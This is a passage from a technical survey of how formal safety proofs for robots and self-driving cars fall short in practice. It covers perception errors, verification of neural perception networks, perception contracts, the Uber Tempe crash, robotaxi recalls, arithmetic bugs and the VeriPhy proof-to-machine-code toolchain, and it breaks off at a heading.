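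These theorems don't depend on how likely an error is. They allow every measurement to be wrong by the full error limit in the worst direction, but they assume that no error ever exceeds that limit. Few sensors come with such a guarantee. If errors in measured distance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm, about 2.3% of readings are more than 10 cm too long. At twenty decisions a second, that is roughly one such reading every two seconds. Other errors grow as the robot drives. If a robot estimates its position by counting wheel turns and is off by 1%, its error reaches 10 cm after 10 m.

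### Missed and invented obstacles

A larger Δp can make up for an inaccurate sensor, but it doesn't help much with a missed obstacle. Suppose the robot is heading for a glass door, and the laser pulses go through the glass to a wall 5 m behind it. To cover this error, the robot would need 5.60 m of clear floor before accelerating towards any fixed obstacle. If there is nothing behind the door, the perception module may report no obstacle at all, leaving no measured position to compare with the true one.

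A single missed reading can cause a collision. Suppose the robot has accelerated at the last permitted moment, as in the example with late brakes, and now has to brake immediately. If the wall is missing from the data for just that decision, the robot may accelerate for another 0.05 s. It then hits the wall at 0.46 m/s, even if it brakes fully from the next decision on. If the wall is missing for half a second, the robot hits it at about 1.5 m/s without braking.

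Developers can reduce this risk by making the software keep detected objects in memory for a few frames, which works well if misses are independent. A detector that misses an object in 1% of frames at random would miss it ten times in a row with probability 10⁻²⁰. But successive frames show almost the same scene, so if glare hid the object in the first frame, it probably still does in the tenth. These errors also cluster in unusual scenes, so a detector's average accuracy on ordinary roads is a poor predictor of how often they occur.

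If the sensors report an obstacle that isn't there, the safety theorem still holds, because the robot may always brake. But false obstacles can keep the robot from ever reaching its destination, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. Developers therefore have a reason to delay braking until the software has confirmed the obstacle, which makes late detections more dangerous.

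### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

Closing this gap by proving that the perception module never misses a pedestrian would require a specification. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask what that specification could be for a module that tells people from other objects. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and nobody knows how to write a formula that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian, although researchers can prove narrower properties of perception networks. Labelled examples can't replace the formula because they give the answer only for the images in the collection.

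Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. This is much easier to write down and doesn't mention pixels. But it is a requirement in Jackson's sense, and proving it still requires facts about the environment, including how the camera's images depend on what is in front of it. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the relevant variables for rush-hour traffic.

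A robot can avoid some of this difficulty by ignoring labels. In the model that Mitsch and colleagues use, an obstacle is the closest point that the lidar or radar detects, and the same top speed V applies whatever object that point belongs to. The robot needs labels again if each kind of obstacle has its own V.

### A guarantee for learning from images

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hunt, Fulton and colleagues connected a dL proof to images. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and it may try millions of unsafe ones. Hunt and colleagues wanted to prevent unsafe actions from the start.

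In one system, the learning program receives an image and proposes an action. A separate neural network, the object detector, extracts the positions of the objects that matter for safety. A monitor then checks the action against those positions. The monitor is derived from a model proved safe in KeYmaera X. If the action fails, the system replaces it with a random one that passes.

Hunt and colleagues' main theorem is that the system stays safe throughout learning, given four assumptions. The detector must place every object within a distance ε of its true position, and the maximum number of objects must be known. The system must start in a safe state and always have a safe action available. The models of the physical motion and of the program's behaviour must also be correct. Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy". That seems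 too generous for the detector assumption, which rules out missed objects.

The theorem also establishes only that the *detected* positions are safe. Extending this to the true positions requires a margin for the detector's error in the safety condition, which Hunt and colleagues include in a one-dimensional example. The detected positions must also move as the model describes. If the detector places a fixed wall at 2.00 m and then at 2.03 m from the same spot, both readings may be within ε of the true distance, but the wall appears to have moved. A model with fixed obstacles doesn't allow that, so strictly speaking the theorem no longer applies. Mitsch and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate variables for the true and measured positions.

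Hunt and colleagues tested the system in four simple two-dimensional simulations and compared it with the same learning algorithm without the monitor. The table gives medians over at least four runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions, unmonitored | Unsafe actions, monitored | Final reward, unmonitored | Final reward, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect X's, avoid O's | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
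| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up a room | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, the program can earn more reward by hitting obstacles, because collisions create new messes for it to clean up. The monitor prevented this too, and keeping the program safe reduced its reward very little in all of the tasks.

The experiments show that the monitor works when the detector does, but the detection task was easy. Hunt and colleagues trained the detector on pictures made by pasting a single image of each object onto a background, and the objects in the simulations never change size. A detector on a real robot has to recognise people who were not in its training images, in any clothes and any light.

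### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the system classified her in the last seconds:

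| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
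| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Each change therefore erased the evidence that the woman was walking across the road. The system never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system tracked her until the crash, and a limit on position error such as Δp may well have held the whole time. But the system misclassified her and mispredicted her path, and no limit on position error describes those errors.

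They also prevented the car from stopping in time. At 3.9 s before impact, it was 74 m away and travelling at 20 m/s. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², building up to this at 5 m/s³, so it could have stopped the car in about 42 m. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 s before impact, braking within these limits could no longer prevent the collision. The software then delayed braking for another second, during which the car covered almost 19 m. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and the software didn't warn the operator until the delay was over.

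The NTSB mainly blamed the human operator rather than perception. It gave the probable cause as her failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its risk assessment and operator supervision. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The change fixes one known error but doesn't limit the others.

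### Closed lanes and smoke

Commercial robotaxis still have trouble with unusual scenes. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 of them after several had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. According to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), the software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. All the recalled cars had the fault. Perception errors can therefore also cluster across a fleet, since cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks.

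The problem came up again in November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. More accurate distance measurements might not prevent either failure. A car can locate every traffic cone to the nearest centimetre and still not recognise that the cones close the lane.

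Smoke causes a different difficulty because it can both hide an obstacle and reflect laser pulses as if it were one. Another robotaxi company, Zoox, issued a recall in July over the risk that smoke could confuse its vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*).

### Hidden people and deliberate deception

The proof of passive orientation safety allows for a limited field of view, but it defines that field only by its angle and does not account for objects that block the view. Even a perfect perception module can't detect someone standing behind a pillar. If that person steps out and the robot hits them, the theorem still holds, because they were not visible when the robot chose its path.

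A more cautious robot could assume that someone is about to come around every blind corner at 1 m/s. It would then have to slow to about 0.3 m/s when passing 0.5 m from an open doorway.

People can also deceive sensors on purpose. Seshia and colleagues note that, by 2016, researchers had shown that small changes to an image, which a person might not notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. The theorem about position error already covers an attacker who can shift each measurement by at most Δp, because it allows for the worst measurement every time. But a small change to the pixels can make the object disappear from the detector's output instead of slightly shifting its measured position, and then the assumption behind the theorem is false. Hunt and colleagues left protecting their detector against such attacks for later work.

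## Can a neural perception module be brought inside the proof?

Hunt and colleagues' theorem assumes that the object detector is accurate. Other researchers have tried to prove properties of the perception network itself, or of the whole loop of camera, network, controller and plant. Each method still needs an assumption about perception, but it is usually easier to test.

### A stable answer can be wrong

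A trained neural network is a long but fixed calculation, so a program can work out limits on its output for a whole range of inputs. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, 2x − y), where x and y are the brightness of two pixels. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, the result lies between 0.5 and 1.1. A neural network verifier passes such limits from layer to layer until it reaches the output. The limits are often wider than necessary, because simple versions of this method ignore that many neurons depend on the same pixels. If they are too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the range of inputs and tries again on each part.

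Much of this work has been about *robustness*. The verifier starts from one image, lets every pixel change by a small amount, and tries to show that the output barely changes. For the robot, a robustness proof might show that changing each pixel of a certain photograph by up to 1% can't move the distance reading by more than 2 cm. An attacker who can make only such changes to that photograph then can't hide the wall from the robot.

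A robust network can still be inaccurate. A network that reports 3 m for every image is perfectly robust, but a robot that relies on it will drive into the wall. The proof also covers only images very close to the chosen photographs. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that this kind of proof accounts for noise but not for skid marks on a runway or changes in lighting. A shadow on the floor can change thousands of pixels by far more than 1% even when the distance to the wall stays the same.

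### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Katz and colleagues wanted a proof that covers the different images a camera could take from the same position. Their example is a small aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula converts these estimates into a steering angle.

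The team collected 10,000 images of a 200 m stretch of runway from a flight simulator and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They used these to train a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network, the generator, learns to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. They connected the generator's output to the steering network's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, few enough for a verifier to handle.

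Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, calculated the range of steering angles for each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error, and that it gets close to the centreline within 16 s.

This proof assumes that the generator can produce every image the camera might take, which is not strictly true. Katz and colleagues doubt that it can exactly reproduce even the images it was trained on, so they measured how far each training image is from the nearest one it can produce. The distances were mostly small, but a small difference between images doesn't guarantee a small difference in steering. They suggest combining the method with robustness, so that a future proof would also cover small pixel changes to each generated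 image.

A bad generator can make the proof easier. One that the team tried and rejected seemed to produce only views of the gaps between the centreline dashes. A proof based on it would not have covered any image with a dash in view, and the verifier would not have given a warning. Similarly, a badly written test in a hybrid program can discard the runs that end in a crash.

Taxiing is also a fairly simple task. The original camera images were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels, and *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists the reduction to 8 by 16 among the simplifications that made the proof feasible. The paper also introduces a harder problem that resembles the robot and its wall, in which a car must stop before a stationary obstacle. The car makes twenty decisions a second, using images of 32 by 32 pixels from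 a driving simulator. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) solves the grey version completely and most of the colour version. The table shows the results for 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds.

| Images | Work | Proved safe | Unsafe run found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
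| Grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Akinwande and colleagues had so far analysed only three of the undecided colour cells. The grey version took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The controller was unsafe from over a third of the cells, although a cell counts as unsafe if even one run from it is unsafe.

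For the colour version, the team built a new generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range, so it is clear which conditions the proof covers. The proof lets these conditions change arbitrarily from one frame to the next, so it doesn't depend on how perception errors in successive frames are related. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator without such variation, which is easier to verify but covers only one image per state.

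More accurate perception can be harder to verify. With about ten hours of computing per network, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells for a small convolutional network but only 10 for a much larger one that uses attention, the mechanism behind modern language models. The larger network's average distance error was 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the smaller one. The colour results in the table are for a convolutional network that replaced the original problem's attention network. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a camera, and they trained it only on simulated images.

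A proof doesn't need a learned generator if the scene is simple enough. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits an image into objects and calculates bounds on each pixel's value as the objects move. It applies this method to standard control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, where a program draws the whole scene from a few known shapes.

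### Perception contracts

Another approach is to ask how accurate perception has to be. A *perception contract* specifies which readings are acceptable in each state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes such a contract as a simplified stand-in for the perception module that, in some range of conditions, allows every reading the real module can produce and possibly others. If the system stays safe for every reading the stand-in allows, it also stays safe with the real module in those conditions.

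In the wall example, the controller might accelerate while moving at 1 m/s only if the distance reading is above 0.70 m, which is 10 cm more than the proof requires. The contract would then require the reading not to exceed 0.70 m when the wall is 0.60 m away or closer. At 0.60 m the reading may be 10 cm too long, and at 0.55 m it may be 15 cm too long. At 3 m any reading is safe. Readings that are too short are always safe, since they only make the robot brake early. A full contract would include such a limit for every speed.

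Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network satisfies this contract. A network that is often wrong by a metre at long range can satisfy it, while one that is usually accurate to a centimetre breaks it by reading 0.71 m when the wall is 0.60 m away. The contract mentions only distances, so it doesn't need a definition of a wall in pixels, which nobody can give. However, it has to hold for every image the camera might take near the wall, and developers can test only a sample of those. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* reports that earlier work on lane keeping and aircraft landing could prove safety from such contracts, but checked only empirically whether the perception module met them.

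A failed test can still be useful because it shows where perception breaks the contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applied the method to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. The method identifies positions and lighting conditions in which they can do this safely, and it can also find conditions that may be unsafe, such as a low sun. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) works in the other direction, from a reading to a set of states that should include the true one. A controller can then account for the most dangerous state in the set.

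### From one frame to a whole run

Testing a contract gives a per-frame success rate, and even when that rate is high, the contract may be unlikely to hold for a whole run. A robot that processes 20 frames a second processes 200 in a 10-second run. If the contract holds on each frame with probability 0.99, and the frames are independent, it holds throughout the run with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. At 0.9999 per frame, the probability is about 0.98.

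Real frames aren't independent, because successive images are so similar. The probability for the whole run then depends on how the failures are distributed:

| Success rate per frame | Whole run, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.9999 |

At a success rate of 0.99, the best case is that perception fails for the full ten seconds of one run in every hundred and the other 99 runs are flawless. In the worst case, something like a flickering lamp causes a failure every hundred frames, so no run is flawless. Real failures tend to cluster, so the share of flawless runs is probably higher than 0.13. But clusters are also more dangerous than isolated failures, because a robot may tolerate one wrong reading but not a hundred in a row.

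The lowest values in the table come from the *union bound*: however the failures are distributed, the probability of at least one is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for the individual frames. That sum is 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02 for a failure rate of 0.0001, but 2 for a failure rate of 0.01, which gives no information. A developer who can't assume independence therefore needs a very high success rate on each frame.

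An average rate can also hide differences between scenes. Suppose 99% of runs take place in ordinary light, where the contract holds on 0.9999 of frames, and 1% face a low sun, where it holds on only half. The average is about 0.995 per frame, which gives a 0.36 probability that the contract holds on all 200 frames of a run, if frames are treated as independent. Calculated separately, that probability is 0.98 for runs in ordinary light and almost zero for runs into the sun. If the robot then moves to a building with large west-facing windows, the old average is of little use.

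### TaxiNet in daylight and in the dark

Boeing developed a perception network called TaxiNet for an experimental system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used TaxiNet's measured error rates to estimate how often the whole system fails. They note that an earlier method by Hsieh and colleagues gave a probabilistic guarantee about perception that didn't translate into a probability that the whole system is safe.

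Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions into five classes and its headings into three (left, straight and right), then counted how TaxiNet classified 11,108 images. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network classed 67.5% as straight, 30.4% as left and 2.1% as right. The team replaced the camera and the network with a random choice that follows the measured proportions, so the size of the network doesn't matter. They combined this with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and a model checker calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn more than 35° from the taxiway's direction.

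The first two decisions can be worked out by hand from the published proportions. An aircraft that starts straight on the centreline turns right at its first decision with probability 0.27, mostly because the network misclassifies its heading as left. Once it is pointing right, another misclassification turns it further right, beyond the 35° limit, with probability 0.04. The chance of exceeding the limit this way within two decisions is therefore about 1%. The coarseness of the model probably contributes to this, since any turn moves the aircraft into the next heading class.

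The team also added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The check accepted 82% of the images, and on those the network's accuracy for headings rose from 70% to 76%. This reduced the calculated risk.

The calculation assumes that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will see, and that the distribution of these images doesn't change over time. Even if both assumptions hold, the test can miss rare errors. In 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, the network never classified it as pointing right, so the model assigns this mistake a probability of zero. But if its true rate were 0.14%, a sample of this size would still contain no such mistakes about one time in twenty.

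In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues separated Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps. The table gives the worst case for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting straight on the centreline.

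| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Chosen at random at every step | 0.307 |

The last row shows the result of pooling all the images. It is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the correct value in the dark. Watson and colleagues instead use a separate table of error rates for each condition. They also prove a rule for conditions that change unpredictably. If the probability of an error is at most ε in each stretch of driving, then over k stretches it is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The rule requires each stretch to end within the range of starting situations for which ε was calculated. Someone also has to list all the conditions in advance and collect images of each, so a system analysed for bright and dark taxiways has no guarantee in fog.

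### Margins and conformal prediction

If the perception error has a known limit, the controller can allow for it. Mitsch and colleagues did this by adding a distance, and Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, did it for safety filters. If the estimated state can be wrong by up to ε, the filter replaces the usual condition, h′ + α(h) ≥ 0, with

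h′ + α(h) ≥ ε(c₁ + c₂·|u|)

where u is the command, and the constants c₁ and c₂ limit how much an error in the state can change the left-hand side. Stronger commands need a larger margin because an error in the state also affects the estimate of what the command will do.

Dean and colleagues tested this on a simulated Segway, using a learned model to estimate its position and tilt from camera images. They trained the model on 800 images and set ε to 0.2. The Segway left its safe range of tilt angles and turning speeds with an ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the new one. The largest error during the successful run was 0.201, so the assumption did not quite hold even in this small experiment. The theorem also assumes a single image is enough to determine the state, which rules out scenes where something hides the obstacle.

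*Conformal prediction* is a way to get such a limit from data. A developer records 99 runs, notes the largest perception error in each, and sorts these 99 numbers. The 95th smallest becomes the limit. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so it has at least a 95% probability of staying within the limit. This requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the runs would not change their joint probability, but errors don't have to follow a bell curve. Whole runs can be exchangeable even though successive frames aren't, so using one number per run avoids assuming that frames are independent.

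In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a model of a small racing car that uses lidar to drive round a corner. Perception was worst near the corner, so a single error limit would have been too pessimistic elsewhere. They divided the track into regions, gave each its own limit, and divided the 5% allowance for failure among them. They then calculated every position the car could reach if its errors stayed within these limits. With a probability of at least 95%, the car therefore stays at least about 21 cm from the walls for the whole five-second run. In 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the limits 97.5% of the time.

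For a robot that works near people, 95% confidence per run is low. Bounding the failure probability at one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration runs. A new controller also needs new runs, because it may take the robot to places where perception is better or worse.

The guarantee on the limits does not cover a change in the camera images unless the calibration runs included that change. In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues blurred the images, although the network had not encountered blur in training. The limits still held in about 95% of test runs, but the calibration runs had the same blur.

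### Models that map images and instructions to actions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "go to the red area", and directly outputs robot commands. It may never calculate a distance to the wall that a contract could constrain, and it is far too large for current verifiers.

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) verify only the small network that chooses the robot's actions. A large model condenses the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network receives these numbers together with lidar distances or the robot's position. It has two layers of 32 neurons, so a verifier can analyse it. The safety rules have to hold for every possible list of numbers, so the proof doesn't depend on the large model understanding the scene correctly.

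The verifier certified 91% of the small network's input range in a test with SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, and a simulated indoor robot. The certificate is statistical, giving 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified range is unsafe. In the remaining 9%, a separate program checks each action while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones. This eliminated rule violations, which had occurred in 2.7% of test runs. The program replaced only about 1% of actions, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 80% to 68%.

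Corsi and colleagues also tried a related system on a physical robot. It used a language instruction and lidar but no overhead image. In 18 runs with the additional check, the robot never collided and reached its goal 61% of the time. Without the check, it reached the goal equally often but collided in 28% of runs.

This method removes the camera from the safety argument and relies instead on the lidar, which can miss a glass door. Some requirements also can't be expressed in terms of lidar distances. Corsi and colleagues give the example of not placing a glass cup near the edge of a table, which requires the robot to recognise the cup.

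A check on the images themselves could cover such cases, but it would probably have to be learned. *Pre-VLA* (2026) uses the internal features of a large model to judge whether a proposed sequence of actions is valid before the robot carries it out. The paper calls this "runtime verification", but the check is another neural network, and someone has to measure its error rate.

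## Does the running machine match the program in the proof?

A robot with perfect sensors that moves exactly as its equations describe can still hit a wall, because it runs machine code compiled from source code somebody wrote, not the hybrid program in the proof. The machine code shares a processor with other programs and stores every number in a fixed number of bits. Any of these differences can introduce an error without invalidating the proof.

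### A distance test that passes when it should fail

A dL proof calculates with real numbers, but many small controllers use only whole numbers. Take the robot from the wall example, but let it accelerate at up to 0.9 m/s² instead of 1. The condition for accelerating is still

distance > s²/2b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Ts)

which at 1 m/s gives 597 mm. Suppose the code works in whole millimetres and drops the fraction after each division, as C does with integers. A/b is 900/1000, which becomes 0, and AT²/2 is 1.125 mm, which becomes 1 mm. The code therefore calculates a threshold of

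500 + (0 + 1)(1 + 50) = 551 mm

If the robot is 560 mm from the wall, the test passes when it should fail, so the robot accelerates for one more period, brakes fully and hits the wall at 0.27 m/s. With A = 1 m/s² the same code gives 602 mm, only half a millimetre too little, so a developer testing that robot would probably not notice the bug.

Floating-point arithmetic prevents this mistake, but it also rounds. In the standard 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a test for "more than 0.3 m" wrongly passes. That error is smaller than the width of an atomic nucleus, but small errors can add up in a program that runs for days. Malecha, Ricketts and colleagues write in *Towards Foundational Verification of Cyber-physical Systems* that 28 American soldiers died because a Patriot missile system's software mishandled such inaccuracies.

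### Other gaps between the proof and the motors

| Gap | What the proof assumes | What might happen to the robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program makes only choices that the model allows | A programmer leaves the reaction distance out of the threshold |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code says | The compiler swaps two numbers in the threshold calculation |
| Scheduling | A decision comes at least every T seconds | The operating system is busy and skips one decision, and the robot hits the wall at up to 0.46 m/s |
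| Messages | The controller reads the present distance | A reading waits 0.1 s in a queue, and the robot is 10 cm closer than it indicates |
| Settings | The constants describe this robot | Someone loads the settings of a robot that brakes twice as hard, and the threshold drops to 0.33 m |
| Processor | Variables keep their values | One flipped bit turns a stored distance of 5 cm into 57 cm |
| Prover | The formula is valid | A bug in the prover lets a false theorem through |

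A developer can allow for slow scheduling and late messages by assuming a larger T and a larger position error, provided the delays have a known maximum, which an ordinary operating system doesn't guarantee. A larger margin does little to protect against a miscompiled program or a flipped bit, because these can cause errors of any size.

### VeriPhy, from the proof to machine code

The corridor robot mentioned earlier came from VeriPhy, a chain of tools that Bohrer and colleagues used to try to close several of these gaps by proof. They started from the robot's safety proof in KeYmaera X.

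The model in that proof leaves the choice of speed open, whereas a real controller has to pick one. VeriPhy therefore accepts a controller from anyone, in any programming language and without a proof, and runs it inside a *sandbox*. KeYmaera X generates a *controller monitor* from the model, a formula that decides whether the model allows a proposed command. For the corridor robot at distance d from the obstacle, it accepts a new speed v⁺ if

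(d ≥ T × maximum speed and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ maximum speed) or v⁺ = 0

together with some bookkeeping conditions, for example that the controller has reset its clock. If the command fails, the sandbox sets the speed to zero instead. It also contains a plant monitor, which compares the sensor readings with the model. A further proof in KeYmaera X shows that the sandbox inherits the safety of the original model.

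The monitors use real numbers up to this point. The next step replaces each number with an interval, a pair of 32-bit integers with the true value between them. VeriPhy rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and replaces a value that no longer fits with plus or minus infinity. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. In a talk about VeriPhy, Bohrer and colleagues illustrated this with π in [3, 4] and e in [2, 3]. The claim π < e + 3 is true, π < e is false, and π < e + 1 is unknown because both sides lie in [3, 4].

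If the monitor's answer is unknown, the sandbox treats the command as unsafe. In the rounding example, A/b would lie in [0, 1] and AT²/2 in [1, 2], which puts the threshold between 551 and 604 mm. At 560 mm the answer is unknown, so the robot brakes. The robot therefore has to brake at distances up to 604 mm, although 597 mm would have been enough. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle that whenever the interval calculation gives a definite answer, exact calculation with real numbers gives the same one.

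VeriPhy then writes the sandbox as a program in CakeML, a language whose compiler comes with a proof that the machine code behaves like the source. The team proved that the CakeML program implements the sandbox, so the chain of proofs extends to machine code for ARM and x64 processors. The end-to-end theorem excludes the case where the compiled program runs out of memory and exits. If that happened on a robot whose motors hold their last command, the robot would keep driving.

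None of these proofs shows that the program meets its deadlines. The sandbox clears unused memory after every cycle to keep its running time predictable. The plant monitor checks the clock, but this detects a late cycle only after it has happened.

### Checking the checker

The whole chain depends on the first proof, so a bug in KeYmaera X could undermine everything after it. Researchers found a subtle error in how KeYmaera X renamed variables when they formalised dL in the theorem provers Isabelle and Coq.

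Bohrer and colleagues extended that formalisation by about 7,000 lines and used it to verify a small *proof checker*. KeYmaera X now exports its proof as a list of logical steps, up to about 200,000 for the sandboxes in the paper, and the checker rechecks them. Running the checker inside Isabelle would have taken days, so they translated its definitions by hand into HOL4, a similar prover that can produce CakeML programs, and compiled it. The compiled checker checks the corridor robot's proof in 6.5 s. A false safety theorem about the robot would now be accepted only if both KeYmaera X and the checker accepted it.

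Bohrer and colleagues list what they still have to trust:

- The cores of Isabelle and HOL4, about 12,000 lines of code, and the hand translation between them.
- The parser that reads the exported proof, which they wrote by hand and did not verify. The checker prints the theorem it has checked, so a person can compare it with the intended one.
- The solvers that settle the arithmetic. The checker's own correctness theorem assumes that every arithmetic claim in the proof is true.
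- Memory isolation, meaning that the unproved controller can't overwrite the sandbox's data.

Arithmetic solvers are the hardest of these to remove from the trusted base. A solver can sometimes supply a certificate that a simple program can check, but according to Platzer, this works in practice only for problems of medium complexity. Solvers that justify every step can handle only problems with few variables. Other tools are easier to remove. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) turns certificates from programs that calculate where a system can move, such as Flow*, into proofs for KeYmaera X. A bug in Flow* might then produce a certificate that KeYmaera X rejects, but not a false theorem.

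The operating system handles memory isolation, and verified software exists for this. An American research programme used a formally verified microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, on a quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter.

The list of trusted tools leaves out the code that connects the sandbox to the outside. VeriPhy needs six small functions for this, for instance to read the sensors and drive the motors, and the user has to supply them. The theorem assumes that they meet a specification of about 150 lines. For example, it assumes that the distance function returns the true distance.

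All the proofs would also still hold if a programmer made a mistake in converting units. The corridor robot counts time in milliseconds, speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres, so that speed times time gives distance in the right unit. At its top speed of 25 cm/s, with T = 220 ms, the robot has to stop driving 5.5 cm from the obstacle. If a conversion mistake made the distance reading ten times too large, the robot would drive on until it was 5.5 mm away.

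### The trial on a real robot

Bohrer and colleagues ran the sandbox on a GoPiGo3, a small robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight toward it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. Each control cycle took 180 to 220 ms, most of it spent reading the distance sensor through a Python driver.

With a correct controller, the robot stopped about 3 cm short of the obstacle and the controller monitor did not trigger. The team also wrote a faulty controller that commanded a jump to top speed near the obstacle. The monitor rejected the command, the sandbox took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. When the obstacle moved towards the robot, the robot stopped before reaching it.

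In the team's simulations, hostile obstacles and large sensor errors set off the plant monitor, but small errors did not. The article's text says that stopping then kept the simulated robot safe, but the caption to the same results mentions collisions caused by the environment. Either outcome is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees nothing once the plant monitor has raised an alarm.

The model lets the robot change speed instantly, but the real robot needed about 2.5 cm to stop from 25 cm/s, and the team built this margin into the sensed distance. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so at the same deceleration the robot would need about 40 cm to stop from 1 m/s, and the margin would no longer be a small correction. VeriPhy has also produced sandboxes for a train and for a model that controls acceleration, but the robot trial used neither.

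The sensor's readings were off by up to 3 cm, and it detected an obstacle only about 94% of the time, which at five readings a second is roughly one miss every three seconds. The machine-code proof treats each reading as exact, although intervals could in principle represent the error. The trial is good evidence that the sandbox is fast and precise enough to use, but weaker evidence that the robot is safe, because the robot drove slowly in a straight line towards something it could usually detect.

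### VeriDrone

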